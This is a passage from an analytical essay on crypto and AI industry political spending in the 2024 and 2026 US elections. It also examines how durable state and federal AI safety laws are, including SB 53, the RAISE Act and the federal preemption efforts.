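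Politicians who benefited from the money did not always vote as the industry wanted. In May 2025, Gallego and several early co-sponsors voted against advancing the GENIUS Act. White explains in *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate* that Trump's family company had launched its own stablecoin, which let the president profit from deals such as a $2 billion transaction between an Emirati state-owned firm and the exchange Binance. After another month of talks, Gallego voted yes.

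For comparison, the industry's next bill, the Clarity Act, would have divided oversight of the whole crypto sector between two federal agencies. Its vote figures come from CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

| | GENIUS Act | Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Stablecoins | The whole crypto sector |
| Senate vote | 68–30, June 2025 | 49–50, September 2026 (60 needed) |
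| Democrats in favor | 18 | 0 |
| Industry's political money | $133M in the 2024 races | A further $206M by September 2026 |

The $206 million probably includes donations that the committees had not yet spent, but the fund was clearly no weaker than before, and still no Democrat supported the bill. Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was running for re-election in a closely divided state, had voted for the stablecoin law but voted against this bill. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, attributes the shift to voters' anger over Trump's crypto businesses. Three Republicans also objected that the bill might reduce lending by community banks.

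So the crypto industry's spending may have helped pass a fairly narrow law that already had support in both parties, but it was not enough to pass a larger bill once Democrats had a strong reason to reject it. Preemption of state AI laws looks more like the larger bill, since it already divides Republicans and most Democrats oppose it.

### Sherrod Brown's return

Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026. He had softened his criticism of crypto and now promised to keep "an open mind", according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism*. In May, Republicans worried that Fairshake might stay out of the race (Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026)).

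Fairshake waited until September, days after Democrats blocked the Clarity Act, to confirm that it would spend $30 million against Brown, according to Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026). It looks like Fairshake was punishing the party for its vote, or had held the money back as a threat while it could still affect the vote. By late October it had spent more than $55 million in Ohio, according to Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026). The Sentinel Action Fund, a conservative pro-crypto super PAC, and its sister group spent another $8 million, which is most of the rest of the industry's $64 million.

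Brown won despite $64 million in spending against him, after losing in the same state to a $40 million campaign, so the amount spent can't explain both results. In 2025 Vlasto called Brown's defeat a clear message from voters. By that reasoning, voters sent the opposite message in 2026, but they were more likely reacting to the national mood both times.

A Fairshake spokesman still told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses a slightly different count and separates the races by how close they were.

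| Type of race | Fairshake's side won |
|---|---|
| Its candidate was favored | 74 of 74 |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 |
| Competitive general elections only | 1 of 4 |

Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it on the losing side. A person choosing sides by coin toss would win at least 10 of 18 races about 41% of the time.

Its attacks on individual Democrats had also stopped working reliably. The industry spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton in the Democratic primary for an Illinois Senate seat, about as much as it had spent against Porter. Stratton won the primary and then the seat. Fairshake did better supporting candidates in open primaries, where its winners came from both parties.

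The fund's claim to favor neither party had also become less credible. Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats, according to Grigera Naón. The gap was wider than in 2024, when the ratio was nearly two to one. They spent another $36 million against Democrats, and $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent in Nebraska who had spoken well of crypto. White thinks Fairshake preferred Osborn's opponent because the opponent sat on the Senate Banking Committee.

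Some donors wanted Fairshake to be even more partisan. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who run the exchange Gemini, stopped giving to Fairshake and put more than $21 million into a new super PAC that promises to help carry out Trump's vision for crypto, White reports. A legislator who softens their position on crypto and is attacked anyway, as Brown was, has less reason to cooperate next time. A Democrat who drafted a mild AI bill would also have less reason to cooperate if Leading the Future then paid for the opponent's ads.

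### Policy without public trust

Fairshake did not try to make voters like crypto. Its ads suggest that it didn't expect to, since an industry confident of its popularity would have featured crypto in them. Crypto advocates nonetheless say that their influence comes from voter sentiment, according to The Republic's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies*. Bartlett Naylor of Public Citizen argued in 2025 that most Americans distrust crypto but few vote on it (Public Citizen's *Democrats Unite in Vote to Deny Advancement of GENIUS Act*). If Naylor is right, legislators could support the industry with little risk of losing votes, and it could get a law passed without gaining the public's trust.

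That makes the method harder for AI companies to copy. Voters in 2026 did care about data centers and jobs, so a legislator who sided with the AI industry risked losing votes that ads about law enforcement would not win back.

The crypto industry's closest equivalent to a safety claim is its argument that its preferred laws protect the public. Before the Clarity Act vote, Ryan VanGrack, Coinbase's vice chair, said that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight. "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated," he told NPR (*A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). Leading the Future makes the same kind of policy claim for a national AI framework.

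Opponents did not believe this and thought the bill would write lenient rules into law. Critics pointed out that it gave most of the oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, by far the smaller of the two agencies. Industry executives denied that they were trying to avoid scrutiny. White reports that Warren had said the stablecoin law lacked "the basic safeguards" needed to keep stablecoins from blowing up the financial system.

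These critics based their disbelief on the text of the bills and on Trump's profits, and Warren distrusted the industry long before Fairshake existed, so the money probably did little to change their minds. But eighteen Democrats accepted the stablecoin law's protections, perhaps because outsiders can check whether an issuer holds a dollar for every token. A promise that a small agency will supervise a whole industry well is much harder to check. Nobody seems to have measured whether ordinary voters believed either claim.

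### Carrick Flynn and pandemic prevention

Fairshake spent money to advance its donors' business interests, but the closest precedent for election spending meant to make the world safer also came from crypto. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the exchange FTX, was the main funder of Protect Our Future, a super PAC that supported Democrats who would work on preventing pandemics. The group spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer running in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th Congressional District.

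By late April the super PAC had spent more than $7 million on Flynn. No other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside money, according to *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* (2022) by OPB, the state's public broadcaster. OPB reported that nearly everyone was wondering why a crypto billionaire cared so much.

The money brought Flynn fame and scrutiny, and his campaign had to explain its donor when it could have been explaining its cause. Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) reported that he had voted in two of the past 30 elections and not in 2020. Matt West, a rival, filed an FEC complaint alleging that Flynn and Bankman-Fried were colluding. Flynn's spokesman, Christian Sinderman, replied that the two had never met and that the interest in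 Flynn was "all benevolent" because it concerned pandemic preparedness (Michigan Public (2022)).

The super PAC Protect Our Future spent more than $11 million supporting Flynn, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). In the last days of the race, it also spent more than $800,000 attacking Salinas, a state representative. Salinas won, and Flynn conceded that night and offered to knock on doors for her.

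Flynn came second out of nine, but as an unknown candidate who had rarely voted, he would probably have finished much lower without the ads. The first few million dollars probably made voters aware of him and the later millions made them suspicious, though the vote totals can't show when that change happened. Alex Bores also came second in 2026, with even more outside support and with rivals who also attacked his backers, but he had a legislative record to run on.

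Eth (2022) wrote *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid* as a supporter, for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with its money. Eth thought Flynn could have advanced pandemic prevention by helping to revise bills in committee, with a small chance of getting President Biden's pandemic plan enacted. Eth also thought the movement's lessons from the race might be worth more than the race cost.

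### After FTX collapsed

Eth made that judgment in May 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. Protect Our Future lost its main donor, and its critics could now link its election spending to his fraud.

The Washington Times (2022), a conservative newspaper, pointed out that the super PAC's ten largest beneficiaries were all Democrats. It described the spending as part of a strategy to create "a personal aura of virtue" around Bankman-Fried, with pandemic prevention as a cover for buying influence. The article attacked his motives and the party he had helped, but did not argue that pandemics were less dangerous than he had claimed. Everyone already had independent evidence about that danger from COVID-19.

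The suspicion also spread to people who had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried. When Fairshake began its campaign against Porter, The New York Times' *Crypto PAC Jumps Into Senate Race, Opposing Katie Porter in California* (2024) introduced the new super PACs as successors to his collapsed empire, although different companies funded them. Fairshake still won a series of races that year, which suggests that a donor's disgrace does little harm to ads that never mention the donor's business.

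Supporters of a cause have more to fear from scandal, because they want people to believe what they say. It is unclear how much the scandal harmed pandemic prevention, since Congress had other reasons to neglect it and nobody polled voters before and after on whether they believed warnings about pandemics. The damage could be greater for AI safety if one of the main funders of its campaigns turned out to be dishonest, because the public has no equivalent of COVID-19 to judge AI warnings by.

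## Whether safety laws last when companies and parties fight over them

Congress passed the stablecoin law in 2025, too recently to show whether an industry's money helps a law last. Political scientists have tracked how long older American laws, programs and agencies survive, and their findings suggest what to expect for the AI safety laws the two networks are fighting over. Durability here means how long a law survives before someone repeals it, weakens it or stops enforcing it.

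### Which laws Congress undoes

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked when Congress restructured or ended federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, summarized their estimates in an interview with Niskanen Center podcast host Grossmann. In each of a program's first ten years, there is a 4% or 5% chance that Congress transforms or ends it, including a 1% chance that Congress ends it outright. Over the decade, Congress therefore transforms or ends between a third and two-fifths of programs. About 15% are ended within 20 years. A steady 1% annual risk of being ended would produce 18%, so that risk must fall to roughly 0.6% a year in the second decade.

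Agencies end more often. Lewis (2002) found that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes, because an agency is at greater risk when its opponents gain power. Lewis's study covers a much longer period, though. A reorganization can also end an agency while another office continues its work, so the 62% does not mean that the government abandoned most of what it started.

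Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) built a database of major outright repeals covering more than 130 years. Repeals rise sharply when the majority party is united and has returned to power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in 1994. Ragusa finds in *Undoing Past Policies* that one party's control of both Congress and the White House is only a weak predictor of repeals. A party writing a new law can trade favors to win votes, but a party seeking a repeal can offer only a return to the old policy. Most repeals come within ten years of passage, before a law has gained defenders.

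Scholars seem to disagree about whether support from both parties protects a law. Patashnik told Grossmann that, in Ragusa and Birkhead's data, Congress is more likely to repeal a law that the whole majority party passed alone than one that half of each party supported. But in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. In a later project, they found that Congress is quicker to amend laws passed under divided government.

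The two results are compatible because the studies count different events. Maltzman and Shipan count amendments, including those that strengthen a law, while Ragusa and Birkhead count repeals. A compromise law leaves both parties wanting changes but gives neither much reason to repeal it. A law that one party passes alone can go unamended for years and then be at serious risk of repeal when the other party takes power.

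Two laws from August 2022 fit this pattern. The CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, passed with the votes of 17 Republican senators, while the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidizes clean energy, passed with none. After Republicans won full control of the federal government in 2024, Ragusa thought both laws had a good chance of surviving, since companies stood to lose billions and 18 House Republicans had asked their leader not to repeal the energy credits too soon. In July 2025 Republicans increased the tax credit for chip factories but ended many of the clean energy credits early, even though many of the companies with money at stake were in Republican districts.

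### How a law gathers defenders

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that major reforms last when they create groups with a stake in them, lead businesses to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divide their opponents. Medicare, the health program for older Americans, is the model case. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident that seniors would mobilize to protect their new benefits.

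The Affordable Care Act of 2010 did less well. It survived ten years of Republican attacks and kept its popular ban on charging sick people higher premiums, but it lost its tax on expensive health plans, its cost-control board and its requirement to buy insurance. Patashnik points out that economists had considered several of the lost provisions the most important for controlling costs. Because a law is still in force, people can overlook the loss of provisions that were meant to achieve its goals.

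Patashnik expects trouble for laws that impose large costs on a few groups and spread their benefits thinly. His example is public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, which can do a lot of good but rarely attract a broad coalition. AI safety laws are an extreme case. Their costs fall on a handful of developers, and their main benefit is preventing a disaster, so no voter can point to how they benefited.

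Maltzman and Shipan add that companies hold back from investing in compliance if they expect a law to change. A well-funded campaign against a safety law might therefore weaken it even if the text stays the same, because developers who haven't invested in compliance have little reason to defend the law.

### California, New York and Colorado

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill by state senator Scott Wiener, a fellow Democrat. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict AI transparency bill by Wiener. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed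 that requirement before the final vote.

Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was describing the same law as a possible national model.

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 than the one that became law. The original would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, for changes. In December she signed the bill after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.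 It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final text, and Leading the Future supported it too.

At least 17 Republican state senators had voted for the stronger bill, so Republican opposition did not cause the weakening. Colorado is a clearer example of a weakened law. Its 2024 AI Act, which Democrats passed, dealt mainly with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, expressed reservations when he signed it, and the legislature then postponed it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No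 President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

All three states gave up their strictest provisions while the party that had proposed them held power. Maltzman and Shipan found that unified coalitions can entrench their laws, but this offers little protection when the coalition's own governor asks for changes. Lobbying and litigation seem to have mattered more than election money here, since most of the weakening came before either network had spent much.

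### Federal attempts to override the states

The largest threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into the same budget bill that cut the clean energy credits. OpenAI had asked the White House that spring for relief from state rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the ban from the bill.

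That margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, then withdrew her support. Once the deal collapsed, the ban's supporters had little to gain from voting on the losing side, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, Republicans controlled both chambers and could not unite their own senators on preemption. The vote also came before Leading the Future launched, so neither network's money can explain the result.

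Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were circulating preemption language again by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

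In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a statement that federal policy implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast points out that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws and that the commission cannot preempt them. EPIC opposes preemption on principle, but no court had accepted the administration's theory by late November.

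An executive order can weaken a state law even if the federal government never wins a case against it. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may persuade a governor to ask for a milder bill. Colorado replaced its law while the Justice Department's suit was still pending, but nobody has shown how much the suit contributed, since Governor Polis had wanted changes from the start.

### A bill with sponsors from both parties

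In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of a federal AI law. It would have written existing federal programs into law and overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have been audited twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates objected too. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

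The two sponsors' FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for businesses that use AI. But those three areas are the core of an AI safety law. California and New York regulate two of them, and California's legislators once planned to regulate the third.

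On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. If the federal minimum were a duty to report incidents within seven days, New York's 72-hour rule would survive and California's 15-day rule would give way. But if one law has a shorter deadline and covers fewer companies, it is not obvious which is more protective, and Broadband Breakfast notes that somebody would have to decide.

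Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts in November, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, writes that the result upended Republican plans for preemption. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects Democrats to attempt heavy regulation and Trump to veto it, which would leave room only for a light law. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that outcome, but a veto would still be an obstacle because overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers.

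### The White House accord

Alongside this fight, President Trump and AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to a first deadline of December 31 for setting up internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later.

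The accord's signatories include Anthropic, which paid for campaigns for stricter rules, and Meta, which set aside money for candidates who favor AI, so neither side can easily portray it as the other's product. But the accord is easy to abandon, because Congress never voted on it and a company that leaves breaks no law. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers report safety tests to the government, lasted only until Donald Trump's first day back in office.

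The outside audits could outlast the promise, however, because auditing firms will hire staff and win contracts, and companies will build procedures around the inspections. Patashnik thinks such hard-to-reverse investments protect a law. California gave up the chance to create a group with these investments when it dropped audits from SB 53.

The table gives the party split and the legal position of each measure in early December 2026.

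| Measure | Support by party | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Democrats held enough seats to pass it alone | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 58–1 in the state Senate, 119–22 in the Assembly, for the stronger text | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Democratic legislature and governor | Replaced in May 2026 |
| Ban on state AI laws | Removed by 99–1 in the US Senate | Dead |
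| Executive Order 14365 | No vote | In force; legal reach untested |
| FRONTIER Act | One Republican and one Democratic sponsor | Before the House; under revision |
| White House accord | No vote | Voluntary; first deadline December 31 |

### If the law looks like a rival's product

Some critics expect safety laws to be repealed sooner when companies pay for campaigns supporting them. In their account, opponents describe such a law as a company's weapon, and the party that company opposed comes to see repeal as a victory and repeals the law when it takes power.

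Research on policy durability suggests that laws are less likely to last when they become partisan. Patashnik told Grossmann that once people brand a policy as Democratic, Republicans find it hard to support, even if some of them once did. Ragusa found little evidence that repeals are sincere attempts to fix bad laws, and thinks partisan motives explain them better. Anthropic is easy to brand this way because the White House's AI adviser accused it of regulatory capture and it later fell out with the Pentagon.

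If the argument were right, Republicans who defended state AI laws in mid-2025 should have gradually stopped supporting them as Anthropic's money arrived, and the laws should have become harder to defend among Republicans. Blackburn did shift in December 2025, when she proposed a single federal rulebook to put Trump's order into law, with protections for children and artists. But that was before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action, and she was following a president of her own party.

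Doug Fiefia kept his position despite pressure from the White House, and he won his Republican primary in Utah. In Florida, Leading the Future still supported Byron Donalds despite his apparent opposition to preemption. These cases suggest that a Republican can still defend state rules without looking like a Democrat or an ally of Anthropic.

Many of these Republicans were defending the power of states, or protections for children, rather than safety tests for advanced models. A senator who voted to let Tennessee regulate deepfakes may be willing to let Congress override New York's incident reporting requirements. The FRONTIER Act makes roughly this distinction, leaving child protection to the states but taking developer rules away from them. It could split the coalition that produced the 99–1 vote even if no one mentioned Anthropic.

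The argument has not yet had a fair test, because the 2026 elections shifted power toward the party that is friendlier to state AI rules. A fair test would need a state that passed a safety law under Democrats and then elected a Republican government. Neither California nor New York looks likely to elect one soon. Ohio's House Bill 6 shows that legislators may repeal only part of a law even after bribery behind it is proven.

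### If money on both sides builds defenders

Supporters of company spending expect it to help safety laws last. They argue that when a law benefits everyone slightly, no group has a strong reason to lobby for it, so someone has to fund that lobbying. They say Public First defends safety laws as organized retirees defend Medicare, and that by funding candidates in both parties it gives Republicans a reason to defend the laws too. They think even spending against the laws helps, because it makes voters distrust the companies and ask for binding rules.

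OpenAI's change of position is the best evidence for this argument. A law is more likely to last when its opponents are divided, and by late 2026 OpenAI, the most prominent AI developer, had accepted laws that investors in the same industry were still fighting. However, the company seems to have changed its policy because of its staff and its technology, and nobody close to it credited Public First's ads with the change.

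Governors, senators and state legislators stopped preemption in 2025, and most of them owed nothing to either network. The money came afterward, so it did not create this coalition, though it may have helped keep attention on the issue. Donors are also less dependable defenders of a law than the people who benefit from it. Retirees will always need health care, but a company can stop supporting a rule, as AT&T did. Leading the Future lost Greg Brockman's support within a year, and Public First could lose its donors as quickly.

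The claim about distrust is even weaker. Large majorities want AI rules, but Patashnik gives little weight to polls taken when a law passes. He says most people have no settled opinion on complicated subjects, while interest groups read the details and notice what a clause will cost them. Public anger can stop a conspicuous attempt to abolish state AI laws, but it is unlikely to stop a legislator from raising the revenue threshold, lengthening a reporting deadline or removing an audit.

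Candidates who faced industry-funded attacks or threats offer some evidence on whether politicians will defend these laws. Bores did not change his position when attacked, and another sponsor of the RAISE Act won the nomination. Angela Alsobrooks, by contrast, gave way to the crypto industry after only a threat from Fairshake.

Bores had written the law and Fiefia was sponsoring his own bill, whereas Alsobrooks had no record on crypto to abandon. Attacks may therefore do little to change the minds of the legislators who wrote a law, but much more to discourage the colleagues whose votes it will need later. When state legislatures meet again in early 2027, researchers could get a first indication by comparing how many members sponsor AI safety bills in states where the networks spent money on state races and in states where they did not.

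Tech investors behaved as if the midterms mattered. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the elections. Investors may have been reacting as much to possible limits on data centers as to safety rules. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, perhaps alongside a federal standard.

Any federal AI law in the next two years would need a Democratic Congress and either Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto. Research on how long laws last suggests that votes from both parties would make outright repeal less likely, while divided government would make early amendment more likely. Amendments could strengthen the law or weaken it. If the federal law sets only a minimum standard, stricter state laws would stay in place even if a later Congress lowered it. If the law bars states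 from adding their own requirements, as Congress did for cigarette warnings in 1965, any later weakening would also apply in California and New York.
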